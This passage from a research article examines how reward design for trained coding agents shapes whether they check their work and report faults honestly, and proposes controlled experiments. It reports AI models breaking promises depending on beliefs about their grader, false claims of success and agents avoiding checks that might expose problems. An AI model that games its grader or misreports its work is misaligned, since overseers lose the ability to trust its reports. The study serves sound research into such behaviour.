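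Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by changing what versions of o3 believed about their grader. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other, a much smaller difference than for the late version described earlier. This suggests that the model became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during training. Because both versions came from the same training run, the comparison can't show which part of the reward caused the change.

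Neither OverclaimBench nor the study of developers' conversations varied a reward. Yang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Changing one part of the reward

A causal test would train copies of the same starting model with rewards that differ only in q, a or L. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule of changing one mechanism and holding everything else constant, including the tuning effort. For an agent, the things to hold constant also include the tasks, the turn limit and the scaffold. Tang and colleagues changed their scaffold during training so that preparing a patch automatically ran the related tests. This is a sensible way to get more testing, but in a causal test it would make it impossible to isolate the effect of a reward.

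The formula can supply the predictions. This table uses the worked example again (p = 0.4, d = 0.6, s = 0.5, c = 0.05), starting from a grader that passes 70% of wrong work:

| Reward | V, free reporter | V, bound reporter | Gain from admitting a fault instead of hiding it (a − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.7, a = L = 0 | +0.004 | −0.122 | −0.7 |
| Sound grader: q = 0 | +0.13 | +0.13 | 0 |
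| Credit for admitting failure: a = 0.4 | +0.004 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| Penalty for false claims: L = 3 | +0.202 | +0.202 | +0.2 |

The sound grader should increase useful checks and repairs, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer an honest report of a fault it can't fix. The penalty should improve both checking and reporting. The credit of 0.4 is less than the 0.7 a false claim earns, so it shouldn't change a free reporter's behavior at all.

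If a prediction fails, the four measurements can show why. If the penalty increases the number of checks but not the number of useful ones, the agent has probably learned to run checks whether or not they are useful. If reports become more accurate while useful checks become rarer, the agent may be avoiding checks that could reveal problems it would have to report.

To vary q realistically, a designer can start with a strong test suite and remove some of its tests for one group of runs. The designer should remove the same tests throughout, because real test suites keep missing the same faults, and then score every trained agent with the full suite. When varying a, the designer should keep the share of failure reports they check fixed, because in Hochberg's model the effect of rewarding those reports depends partly on that share.

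Changing q also changes how much the model learns. At the starting point, unchecked work passes 82% of the time. If every task had that pass rate, about 20% of groups of eight attempts would be all passes and give GRPO no learning signal. With a sound grader the pass rate is 40%, and only about 2% of groups would be all passes or all failures. The designer should therefore compare the agents after equal numbers of groups that contain both passes and failures, as well as after equal numbers of training steps.

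Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. Testing one trained agent on 1,000 tasks measures that agent precisely, but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that added small credits among failed attempts. The rate of testing after an edit was 0.301 with the first and 0.311 with the second. If these are shares of 1,500 attempts each, sampling error alone could easily produce the difference. The published error bars for accuracy cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

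Sometimes a suitable comparison already exists but lacks the right measurement. In *VeriCUA*, Wang and colleagues trained two computer-use agents from the same starting point, on the same tasks and with the same budget, but with different judges. One judge wrongly failed 10.0% of successful attempts and the other 4.6%. The researchers logged how often the judges inspected the computer, but didn't report how often the agents checked their own work. Counting the agents' useful checks in the saved attempts would show whether the better judge changed this.

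*Honesty Is a Race* comes close to the full design. Bottman and Oblomkov started from the same model, changed only the rewards, repeated the important conditions with several seeds and counted the counterexamples that worked. For one condition, they also recorded predictions before the runs had finished. They predicted that each model trained with a real checker had a 4–13% chance of staying honest, that every model rewarded at random would collapse, and that the checked models would stay above the randomly rewarded ones. None of the three checked models met the standard for staying honest, and all three randomly rewarded models collapsed. The checked models stayed ahead from step 60 onward.

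The models in this experiment couldn't run code, so looking for a counterexample never used up turns they needed for the task. Repeating the experiment with a coding agent would show whether the same rewards still work when checking does use up those turns.
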